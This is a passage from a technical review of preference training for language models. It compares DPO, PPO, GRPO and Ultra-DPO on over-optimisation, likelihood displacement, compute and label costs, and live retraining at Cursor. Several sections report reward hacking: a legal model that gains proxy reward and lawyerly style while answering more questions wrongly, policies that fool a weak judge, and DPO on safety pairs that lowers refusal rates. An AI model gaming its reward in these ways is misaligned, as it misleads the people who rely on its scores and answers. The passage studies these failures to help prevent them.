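DPO's results follow a similar curve, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β with each loss and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

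With all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. When the penalty was weak, most runs did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost immediately. IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation.

The formula from Gao and colleagues also fits these curves, with the win rate in place of the gold score. But a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the match doesn't show that the causes are the same. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to answers missing from the preference pairs, which is also the explanation in coverage theory. In a toy task with a single preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

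This decline is hard to detect during training because, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy in ranking pairs predicted the win rate. A length penalty didn't remove the decline, which suggests that the policies were exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The falling probability of preferred answers in Tang and colleagues' experiment was partly unavoidable. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble its own samples. The average log-ratio of the preferred answers is then roughly:

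average of ℓ(chosen) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This average therefore drops below zero as soon as the policy changes. In the summarisation runs, win rates rose at first as the average fell, and declined only later.

Whether the fall does harm depends on which answers gain the lost probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall "likelihood displacement" and show that it can occur with one prompt and one-word answers. They used DPO to train OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" became much more likely.

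This happens because of how a model chooses its next token. The model represents the text so far as a vector, h, and multiplies h by each token's fixed vector to get that token's raw score. Tokens with higher raw scores are more likely. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves h in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, and this subtraction removes whatever the two vectors have in common.

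Suppose each vector has just two components, one for agreement and one for emphasis. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is then (1, −1), and moving h by that amount changes the raw scores as follows:

| Token | Vector | Change in raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 |
| No | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| Never | (−3, 1) | −4 |

"No" has gained 2 points relative to "Never", which is what DPO is designed to do. But "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving away from it also means moving towards agreement, and "Yes" gains most. Real models use vectors with thousands of components, and training changes the token vectors too, but Razin and colleagues show that the same difference between vectors determines which tokens gain.

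For longer answers, they measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

H is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of an answer. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. Groups with higher scores caused larger drops in the probability of the preferred answers, while the lowest-scoring group made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

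In one experiment, DPO training meant to make two models refuse more unsafe requests made them refuse fewer. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model preferred refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. These figures are for the training requests, but the rates fell by similar amounts on new ones.

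In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO therefore often trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, which moved probability from refusals to harmful answers. This complicates the advice to label answers from a team's own starting model. Those answers suit the model well, but training on two that say almost the same thing can do harm.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a loss term that rewards the chosen answer, as Pang and colleagues did for mathematics, also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Online DPO might partly correct the problem by itself, because once the policy starts to write harmful answers, some new pairs will contain a refusal and a harmful answer, and the judge can distinguish the two. Razin and colleagues used only fixed pairs, so they didn't test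 this.

### How online runs fail

Online training is exposed to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. The decline in GSM8K accuracy when Ivison and colleagues continued PPO for three passes through the prompts was part of a mixed pattern across tests:

| Test | Result over three passes |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Kept rising |
| GSM8K | Peaked after one pass, then fell |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | Peaked after about half a pass, then fell |
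| MMLU (factual knowledge) | Hardly changed |

GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2 and also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the test partly measures the same preferences that PPO was optimising for. Weakening the KL penalty had a similar effect, with AlpacaEval 2 scores highest at the weakest penalty the team tried, while GSM8K scores fell.

PPO can also fail suddenly. Ivison and colleagues found that training beyond one pass sometimes made the model collapse, and that making several passes over each batch of answers destabilised training. The value model's slow learning also destabilised their runs with larger batches.

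Staying close to the starting model doesn't guarantee safety. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which accuracy fell while KL was still tiny:

| Training step, out of 476 | KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.001 | −0.35 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.002 | −0.34 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.007 | −0.09 | 33% |

The early figures are imprecise because they come from only 84 questions, but the final result is clear. In a test of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4. Training also taught it to sound more like a lawyer, with more citations and legal jargon and answers that were 86 words longer. Rewards based on live users' reactions can be exploited too, as Cursor found with its coding model.

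### Combining human pairs with the policy's own answers

He et al. looked for both kinds of failure by training Qwen2.5 7B with DPO and GRPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using a range of KL penalties. As KL divergence from the starting model grew, DPO's win rate against that model peaked and then fell, even though its accuracy on unseen preference pairs kept improving. GRPO's reward and win rate rose together throughout the range tested. At small KL divergences, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO.

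GRPO might still have declined at a larger KL. The comparison at small KL also needs some caution, because different algorithms can optimise by different amounts at the same KL. Gao and colleagues found that, for a similar gain, PPO moved much further from the starting model than picking the best of several answers did.

Ultra-DPO keeps training on the human preference pairs while it also trains on the policy's own answers. In simplified form, it seeks to:

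maximise: −L_DPO + λ · average of [ β₁ · ℓ(y) − β₂ · ℓ(y) ]

L_DPO is the usual loss on the human pairs, with β₁ as its penalty weight. In the other term, the answers y come from the current policy, and their reward is DPO's implicit score, β₁ · ℓ(y), so Ultra-DPO needs no separate reward model. The last part is a KL penalty with its own weight, β₂, and λ sets how much the policy's own answers count.

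The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the program subtracts the average of the two implicit scores from each score, much as GRPO does with rewards. If β₁ is 0.05 and the answers' log-ratios are 20 and 12, the implicit scores are 1.0 and 0.6, so the advantages are 0.2 and −0.2. The update favours the first answer, though no person or separate model has judged either one.

Ultra-DPO worked best when β₁ was larger than β₂. The average of ℓ(y) over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, so the added term equals λ · (β₁ − β₂) · KL. When β₁ is larger, this term rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model, whereas a normal KL penalty discourages that. In effect, the term amplifies the changes DPO has already made, and training on the human pairs has to keep those changes useful.

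The win rates below are against the starting model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Skywork is a reward model that was not used in training.

| Method | HH-RLHF, win rate | HH-RLHF, Skywork score | UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 84.3% | 6.56 | 69.1% |
| Offline IPO | 84.5% | 8.54 | 72.8% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 7.55 | 68.9% |
| Online IPO | 83.4% | 8.92 | 74.8% |
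| PPO | 80.9% | 7.84 | 72.5% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.15 | 74.2% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 10.39 | 78.4% |

Online methods had no consistent lead over offline ones in this comparison, unlike in most of the earlier ones. Ultra-DPO came first on every measure. With half of the HH-RLHF labels, it had a higher win rate than every other method with all of them. It also beat DPO by 3.5 points with a Llama 3.1 model on another dataset, HelpSteer3. Training it on HH-RLHF took 27.9 GPU-hours, compared with 18.7 for DPO and 30.6 for GRPO with its reward model.

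### Are the comparisons fair?

The comparisons are fair in several respects. Every method started from the same fine-tuned model, and the same judges scored their outputs. He and colleagues tuned each method separately. They repeated the HH-RLHF runs with three random seeds, and Ultra-DPO's lead over DPO was much larger than the variation between seeds. Moving further from the reference model doesn't by itself explain the lead, because DPO got worse when a weaker penalty let it move further too.

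The tuning was uneven, however. The listed settings allow 100 combinations for Ultra-DPO, 24 for DPO and 15 each for PPO and GRPO, and a wider search is more likely to find a good result by luck. Search size can't explain all the differences in results, because SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, had 120 possible combinations and reached only 83.0% on HH-RLHF. GRPO might also have done better with more answers per prompt, since it used four and Lanchantin and colleagues got better results with eight.

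He et al. also argue that online methods drift away from human preferences, because at high KL the methods' implicit scores ranked fewer than half of the human-labelled pairs correctly. This is weak evidence, since Tang et al. saw equally poor ranking in online policies that wrote better answers than the offline ones.

He et al. did not compare Ultra-DPO with GRPO plus the DPO loss, a test that would show whether Ultra-DPO benefits mainly from keeping the human pairs or from scoring its own answers. They did compare it with DICE, which finishes DPO and then trains for another round on pairs ranked by the model's own implicit scores. DICE reached 82.9%, below the 84.9% of DPO alone in that test, which suggests that it matters to do both kinds of training at the same time.

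The implicit scores are a poor guide to quality. They agreed with GPT-5.2 on 60% of pairs of new answers after a fifth of the training and on only 55% at the end, when guessing would give 50%. Giving them too much weight ruined the model:

| λ | Highest win rate during training | Final win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 0.01 | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 0.03 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 54.9% |
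| 0.10 | 83.1% | 2.2% |

The mixture therefore improves on both methods at a well-chosen setting but doesn't remove the risk of failure. Raising λ from 0.03 to 0.05 caused a collapse late in training. A team that tested the model during the run could still have kept a checkpoint with a win rate of 86.9%.

### How long and how hard to train

Teams should decide how long to train by testing newly generated answers, because the loss, pair accuracy and reward can all improve while quality falls. For DPO, they should save and test a checkpoint at least every quarter of a pass through the training data, especially if β is small. For PPO, it makes sense to start testing by half a pass and to treat one full pass as the default limit.

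The tests should include some that don't depend on the reward model's preferences, such as mathematics problems with known answers. If the data include safety pairs, the team should remove pairs whose answers are nearly the same before training starts, and should also measure how often the model refuses unsafe requests.

*EvalStop* (2026) proposes an automatic rule that ends a run after several consecutive declines on outside tests and keeps the best checkpoint. In simulations, the rule wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, while one based only on how far training had progressed wrongly stopped about 65%. The simulated runs followed the kind of curve that Gao and colleagues found, so a real run with a less regular curve could be harder to judge.

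How far a model should move from its starting point during training depends on the reward model's quality and the amount of data. A larger reward model can justify a weaker KL penalty, as it did for Ivison and colleagues. Doubling the number of labels justifies only a little more movement, if the law that Aouad and colleagues found also applies to PPO and DPO. No single KL limit is safe for every task, since the legal model was already getting worse at a KL below 0.01. A team should therefore try several penalties. If two give similar test results, the model with the smaller KL is the better choice because it has had less opportunity to exploit errors that the tests may have missed.

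## What does online training cost, and what can it save?

In published runs, online training has taken between 1.6 and 145 times as much GPU time as offline DPO. The ratio depends mainly on the length and number of answers the model writes. A team that collects labels during training may need far fewer of them. In a simulation at Google DeepMind, the best online method needed less than a tenth as many labels as RLHF that used only labels on the starting model's answers. Whether the saving on labels covers the extra GPU cost depends on the price of a label.

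### Nine hours or three days

Ivison and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs in 9 hours. PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, or about nine times as long in total.

The difference in computing power is less certain. The team used Google TPUv3 pods in two sizes, 128 and 256, but gives the size only for the PPO run, which used the larger one. If DPO ran on the smaller pod, PPO used 17 or 18 times as much TPU time. Another table in the same paper lists 60 hours for PPO instead of three days, which would make PPO about eight times as slow as DPO.

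PPO made one pass through the prompts in 60 hours. Generating answers took more than 95% of that time, leaving under 3 hours for everything else. DPO made three passes through its preference pairs in 9 hours, or 3 hours per pass. If the pods were the same size, learning took about as long per pass in both methods, and generating answers accounted for nearly all of PPO's extra time.

More recent runs on GPUs give a wide range of ratios. In tests of Ultra-DPO, He and colleagues found the lowest ratio, for GRPO on short dialogues. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained models to extract shared, unique and conflicting information from texts, using one H100 GPU for DPO and two to four for GRPO. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured every training stage of Olmo 3.

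| Model or task | Offline DPO, GPU-hours | Online training, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, dialogue | 18.7 | 30.6 | 1.6 |
| Information extraction | 32.6 | 160–320 | 5–10 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 775 | 5,706 | 7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,777 | 17 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 286 | 9,760 | 34 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 661 | 95,900 | 145 |

At $2 per H100-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, the 32-billion-parameter Think model cost about $1,300 to train with DPO and $192,000 to train online. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the costs were $450 and $7,600.

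The Olmo ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat, because DPO's hours don't include generating the preference pairs. The team spent 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer generating synthetic data for several stages, but Morrison and colleagues don't report DPO's share. The online stage also followed DPO instead of replacing it.

Most of the difference between the Think and Instruct models comes from answer length. The Think models' answers averaged over 10,000 tokens during online training, and the longest reached 32,768. At 32 billion parameters, the Think model trained on 33 times as many tokens as the Instruct model in that stage. A company training a chatbot to write answers of a few hundred tokens should expect a ratio nearer the top of the table.

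### Why writing answers takes so long

A language model generates one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 sequential steps. During an update, the whole answer already exists, so the GPUs can process all its tokens in parallel. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this difference as the main reason generation slows down both PPO and GRPO.

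The share of each training step spent generating answers varies. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found a share of at least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four older GPUs. In *SetGRPO* (2026), an ordinary GRPO step took 82 seconds, including 48 generating answers and 18 grading them.

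Slow generation also wastes the GPUs that do the updates. For Olmo 3, generating a batch took about eight times as long as training on it, and the training GPUs sat idle about 75% of the time. Morrison and colleagues note that adding more GPUs for generation didn't fully solve the problem, because a few very long answers could still hold up a batch.

One remedy is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the policy checks them together. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast without changing accuracy during training. Whole training steps became only 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast, because the rest of each step took as long as before. If generation takes 70% of a step, even instant generation would make the step only 3.3 times as fast. Training on slightly older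 answers also saves time. So does staying offline with a better judge, which DP3O did in 42% less time than iterative DPO.

For a model of moderate size, the total can still be small. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates 152 GPU-hours for a GRPO run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, or 19 hours on eight H200 GPUs. The run covers 900 steps of 512 answers each, about 461,000 in total, so each answer takes 1.2 GPU-seconds, including the updates. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $300, though H200s usually cost more than H100s.

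### Extra models in memory

With common settings, a model in training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser's records. A frozen model takes only 2. A 13-billion-parameter network therefore needs about 208 GB while it learns and 26 GB when frozen. If every network is that size, the totals are:

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
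|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 234 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward | 260 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 468 GB |

These totals exclude the intermediate results of each update and the extra copy of the policy that many systems keep for generating answers. DPO can save another 26 GB by computing the reference model's probabilities once before training, because its preference pairs never change.

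In *Tulu 3* (2024), the final PPO run took 520 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model (65 hours on 8 GPUs), 2,880 for the 70-billion one (60 hours on 48 GPUs) and 11,776 for the 405-billion one (46 hours on 256 GPUs). Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took only 72 GPU-hours, so a team that already has preference pairs can add one with little extra compute.

GRPO needs much less memory than PPO, but it may need more answers to learn as much. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In one test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. PPO with 128 attempts per update did as well as GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods did equally well, and GRPO used 18%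 to 29% less compute.

To explain this, Wei and colleagues measure how closely an update points in the best direction for improving the policy. A value of 1 would be a perfect match. For a batch of B answers, the expected value is roughly:

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here ν measures the noise in the estimate, and c is the best match the method could reach with unlimited answers. A value model reduces the noise, but its prediction errors lower c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.6 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers, the match is 0.42 for PPO and 0.27 for GRPO. With 1,000 answers, it is 0.57 for PPO and 0.64 for GRPO, because larger batches average out the noise but don't correct the value model's errors.

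The terminal result may overstate PPO's advantage for preference training. The value model had access to each task's grading tests, which the policy could not see, and a request for a friendly email has no such tests. The experiment also included only one training run per setting. Still, GRPO isn't necessarily the cheaper choice for a team with a small budget.

### Tuning and engineering

Most of the compute goes on experiments before the final run. Morrison and colleagues counted every GPU-hour spent on Olmo 3, including failed runs:

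| Stage | Final runs | All runs | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,947 | 67,269 | 97% |
| Online reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 92% |

Online training used 59 times as much compute as DPO in the final runs but only 21 times as much overall, because trying variants took up a much larger share of DPO's compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, the totals are about $135,000 for DPO and $2.8 million for online training. A smaller team that copies a published recipe can skip much of this experimentation, but it will still need several runs to find good settings. For the largest Olmo model, a full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job, and an unstable cluster stretched the work over several days.

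A team using PPO has more implementation details to get wrong. Ivison and colleagues compared five implementations on eight design choices, such as how to initialise the value model and whether to rescale rewards, and found that all five matched on only one.

Fast generation adds further work that DPO on fixed pairs avoids. Developers usually generate answers with one program and update the policy with another, and must keep copying the new weights from the second to the first. The two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when the weights match. ROLL Flash, a training system described in *Part II* (2025), corrects for this by weighting each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a fixed limit. The Olmo team also had to start a new answer as soon as another finished, which by its estimate avoided wasting 54% of the generation compute.

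### Fewer labels for the same quality

Label savings come from gathering new judgements during training, so a team that adds PPO to a fixed dataset doesn't get them. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari and colleagues measured the possible saving with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, with at most one label per prompt.

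The simulated rater was a reward model built on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each pair of answers, it calculated the chance that a person would prefer the first, then drew the label at random with that probability. The team used the same simulated rater to compare each trained policy with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts.

| Regime | Which answers the rater compares | What happens to the labels |
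|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two from the starting model | They train one reward model, which then trains the policy |
| Periodic RLHF | Two from a policy refreshed every 25,600 labels | Both models train again from the beginning each round |
| Online RLHF | Two from the current policy | Both models update after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The most informative two of 16 from the current policy | Both models update after every 64 labels |

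Even the offline baseline trains the policy on its own answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels online training would save compared with DPO. Asghari and colleagues did try updating the policy online without a reward model. This method did slightly better than offline RLHF but much worse than the version with a reward model.

Online RLHF had a tendency to improve for a while and then collapse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but left the policy worse than it could have been. The team found a better fix in what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number ε added to the signal for each answer:

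signal for answer A = P(A preferred to B) − ½ + ε

If the reward model gives A a 70% chance of winning, the signals without ε are +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. With ε = 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so training encourages good answers slightly more than it discourages bad ones. The paper doesn't explain why this works. One possibility is that opposite signals of equal size gradually make both answers less likely, as can happen in DPO, and ε counteracts that.

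The last regime also estimates the reward model's uncertainty. The team added 100 small predictors with different random starting weights on top of the main network, increasing the parameter count by less than 5%. Each predictor estimates the chance that one answer beats another. The program writes 16 answers to a prompt, which make 120 possible pairs, and sends the rater the pair for which the predictors' estimates differ most.

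A label is more informative when predictors disagree about a pair than when they all rate it a toss-up. If all 100 predictors give an answer a 50% chance of being preferred, another label would change their predictions little. If half give it 10% and half give it 90%, a label would show which half is closer to the truth. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

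Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Online RLHF without the uncertainty model also did much better than the offline baseline, so part of the saving came from labelling the current policy's answers.

The paper's larger claim, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. The team fitted this curve to the win rates, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants:

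win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^−b

The curve predicts that a million online labels would match a billion offline labels. The offline run stopped at 200,000, so the prediction extends its curve 5,000-fold. Over that distance, small errors in b change the prediction greatly. Halving the share of comparisons that the policy loses would take 1,024 times as many labels if b were 0.10, but 323 times as many if b were 0.12.

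Even the tenfold saving might be smaller with human raters. The simulated rater always follows the Bradley–Terry formula, has one consistent set of preferences, and answers instantly. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, so if people needed an hour per batch, the run would spend 13 days waiting. Larger batches would shorten the wait but make the labels less up to date. Other teams will also find the result hard to check, because details needed to reproduce it were deliberately left out of the paper.

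### Which comparisons are worth buying

Choosing pairs carefully doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters, the selection method it tested gave no consistent improvement over random pairs. The method also made each cycle of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies selected pairs differently. Oh and colleagues picked the prompts where the policy's output was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit scores. A large gap can mean that the policy already ranks the two answers correctly, whereas Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs on which their predictors disagreed. Selection did have one benefit in Oh and colleagues' test. The smallest Gemma model sometimes collapsed with random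 pairs, losing around 10 points on average on general benchmarks, but kept its abilities with selected pairs.

Researchers also disagree about which pairs are most informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, where it is hardest to tell which response is better. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got their best results from pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. The two choices serve different purposes, since near-ties help to fit an accurate reward model, while pairs with a clear difference seem to make better training examples for the policy.

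*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that favouring answers with uncertain scores can waste labels. Suppose there are three answers, one good and two equally bad. A program that follows this rule may keep sampling the two bad answers because their scores relative to the good one are uncertain. But if it draws both answers in each comparison from the same policy, it mostly compares the bad answers with each other, which doesn't resolve that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that this can continue for an exponentially long time, and propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy instead.

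*ActiveUltraFeedback* matters most for the cost comparison because it saves labels without training the policy online. For each prompt, 30 existing models write answers, and a reward model with uncertainty estimates picks two for a judge to compare. The reward model then trains on the new labels before picking the next batch. The resulting fixed dataset works with ordinary DPO and needed as little as one-sixth of the labels to match or beat datasets built by older methods. The judge was a large language model, so this saving is also untested with people.

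### The break-even price of a label

Online training pays for itself through labels when a label costs more than:

break-even price = extra cost of online training / number of labels saved

Suppose the extra compute costs $90,000 and online training reduces the labels needed from 200,000 to 20,000. The break-even price is $90,000 / 180,000, or $0.50 per label. At $1 per label, the team saves a net $90,000. At $0.20, it loses $54,000.

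The $90,000 is an assumption, and a chat model of this size might need far less. Based on Asghari and colleagues' description, their online method generates about 32 answers per label, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Their offline baseline generates four per label, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels. The online method may therefore reach the same quality without generating more answers than the baseline.

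The 7-billion-parameter GRPO run used 1.2 GPU-seconds per answer. At that rate, 640,000 answers would take about 210 GPU-hours and cost about $420. Multiplying by 12 to allow for experiments, as in Olmo 3's online stage, gives about $5,000. This estimate is rough because the models and answer lengths differ, and it leaves out engineers' pay, which could easily be the largest expense.

| Case | Extra cost | Labels saved | Break-even price |
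|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute estimate | $5,000 | 180,000 | $0.03 |
| Assumed case | $90,000 | 180,000 | $0.50 |
| Smaller project, 20,000 labels cut to 2,000 | $90,000 | 18,000 | $5.00 |
| Offline alternative with well-chosen pairs | $90,000 | 13,333 | $6.75 |
| Labels already paid for | $90,000 | 0 | None |

The estimate for the smaller project is probably too optimistic, because the saving that Asghari and colleagues measured grew with the number of labels. The fourth case assumes that choosing pairs well would cut the offline requirement from 200,000 to one-sixth of that, about 33,000. The two savings come from different experiments, but the case shows how much the saving from online training depends on what a team would otherwise do.

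Specialist labels can justify online training even at these higher prices. If a doctor earning $120 an hour takes five minutes to compare two long answers, each label costs $10. For ordinary chat, where a comparison might cost well under a dollar, online training is worthwhile only if compute and engineering costs stay low.

### When an AI judge supplies the labels

AI judges remove most of the saving from needing fewer labels. If a judgement costs one cent, avoiding 180,000 labels saves $1,800, far less than $90,000 of compute. A team could label all 200,000 pairs for $2,000 and train offline. Some offline recipes don't need a judge. Olmo 3, for example, pairs answers from a large Qwen model with answers from a very small one.

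An AI judge can also become a large cost in online training, because it has to score the policy's new answers throughout the run. At one cent each, judging the 461,000 answers in the 7-billion-parameter GRPO run would cost about $4,600, roughly 15 times as much as the GPUs. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes using a reward model for most comparisons and sending only the uncertain ones to a strong judge. If the strong judge scored a tenth of the answers, it would cost about $460.

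The money saved on cheap judgements is wasted if the judge is poor. When Oh and colleagues used a small, weak reward model as the judge in online DPO, some policies won over 90% of comparisons according to that judge while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. A team that relies on an AI judge should therefore buy some human labels to check it. Labelling 400 comparisons would cost only $4,000 even at $10 each, and the team could then estimate the judge's rate of agreement with people to within about 5 percentage points.

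## How are deployed models retrained on live feedback, and what goes wrong?

In live updating, a company logs how people use its deployed model, turns their reactions into rewards and trains the model on them. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it, and the next cycle uses reactions to that version. Cursor, the code editor company, has run this cycle in about two hours for one model and five for another, and reports improvements in both. The usual weakness is the reward, because the model can learn to give answers that draw good reactions, or avoid bad ones, without being more useful. User ratings contributed to the best-known failure, a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025.

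### From weekly rounds to a cycle of hours

Anthropic's weekly loop in 2022 collected feedback from crowdworkers instead of users, but it had most of the same steps. In each round, Bai and colleagues trained a new reward model and policy instead of continuing to train the previous ones. They also deployed several versions at once because RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied. According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta typically followed a similar weekly schedule for Llama 2.

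To test whether the newer answers helped, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all came from early models. The second's came in equal thirds from early models, a reward model's picks among several answers, and policies trained in the weekly loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain didn't depend on having more labels.

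Asghari and colleagues point out that retraining from scratch each round takes more total compute as the rounds get shorter. If data arrive evenly over k rounds and each round trains on everything collected so far, the total work is (k + 1)/2 times that of training once at the end. That is 5.5 times the work for 10 rounds and 50.5 times for 100. A cycle of a few hours therefore has to continue from the current weights, which takes less compute but lets mistakes carry over from one version to the next.

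### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that reads and edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company retrains it:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
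2. A data pipeline turns the responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Automatic tests check the new version for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts collecting again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Live updating is in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. A simulation can copy the programmer's computer closely, but simulating the programmer is much harder, so Cursor also uses real sessions.

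One of the automatic tests is CursorBench, described in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median request is 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two versions of SWE-bench, a public test based on bug fixes. CursorBench is therefore closer to real work, though engineers who build a code editor may not work like its customers.

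Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, giving different users different versions of the product and comparing the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the agent that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but Cursor reported the figures itself, without baseline rates, numbers of users or margins of error. The test also had no offline arm, such as a copy of the model trained once on a week of saved logs, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from the fast cycle.

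### Why Cursor wants fresh reactions

Cursor had first used the method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

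0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth showing only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

Tab learns by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO. The update follows this rule:

gradient of average reward = average of (reward × gradient of log π(suggestion | code))

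The average on the right must be taken over suggestions from the current policy. After one update, the logged suggestions come from the previous policy, so the estimate is no longer exact. Cursor therefore deploys the updated model and collects new reactions. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours per update, during which the model would receive 25 to 33 million requests.

Old data are a bigger problem with live users than with a reward model, because users can react only to answers they have seen. If an update leads Tab to make a new kind of suggestion, the old logs contain no reactions to it. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues report that the reward is so noisy that training needs large batches even with on-policy data, and that off-policy training would increase the risk of over-optimisation. These are good reasons to prefer fresh data, but Cursor hasn't published a comparison of different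 retraining intervals. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, DPO did as well with answers up to 99 updates old as with new ones.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to about 54.

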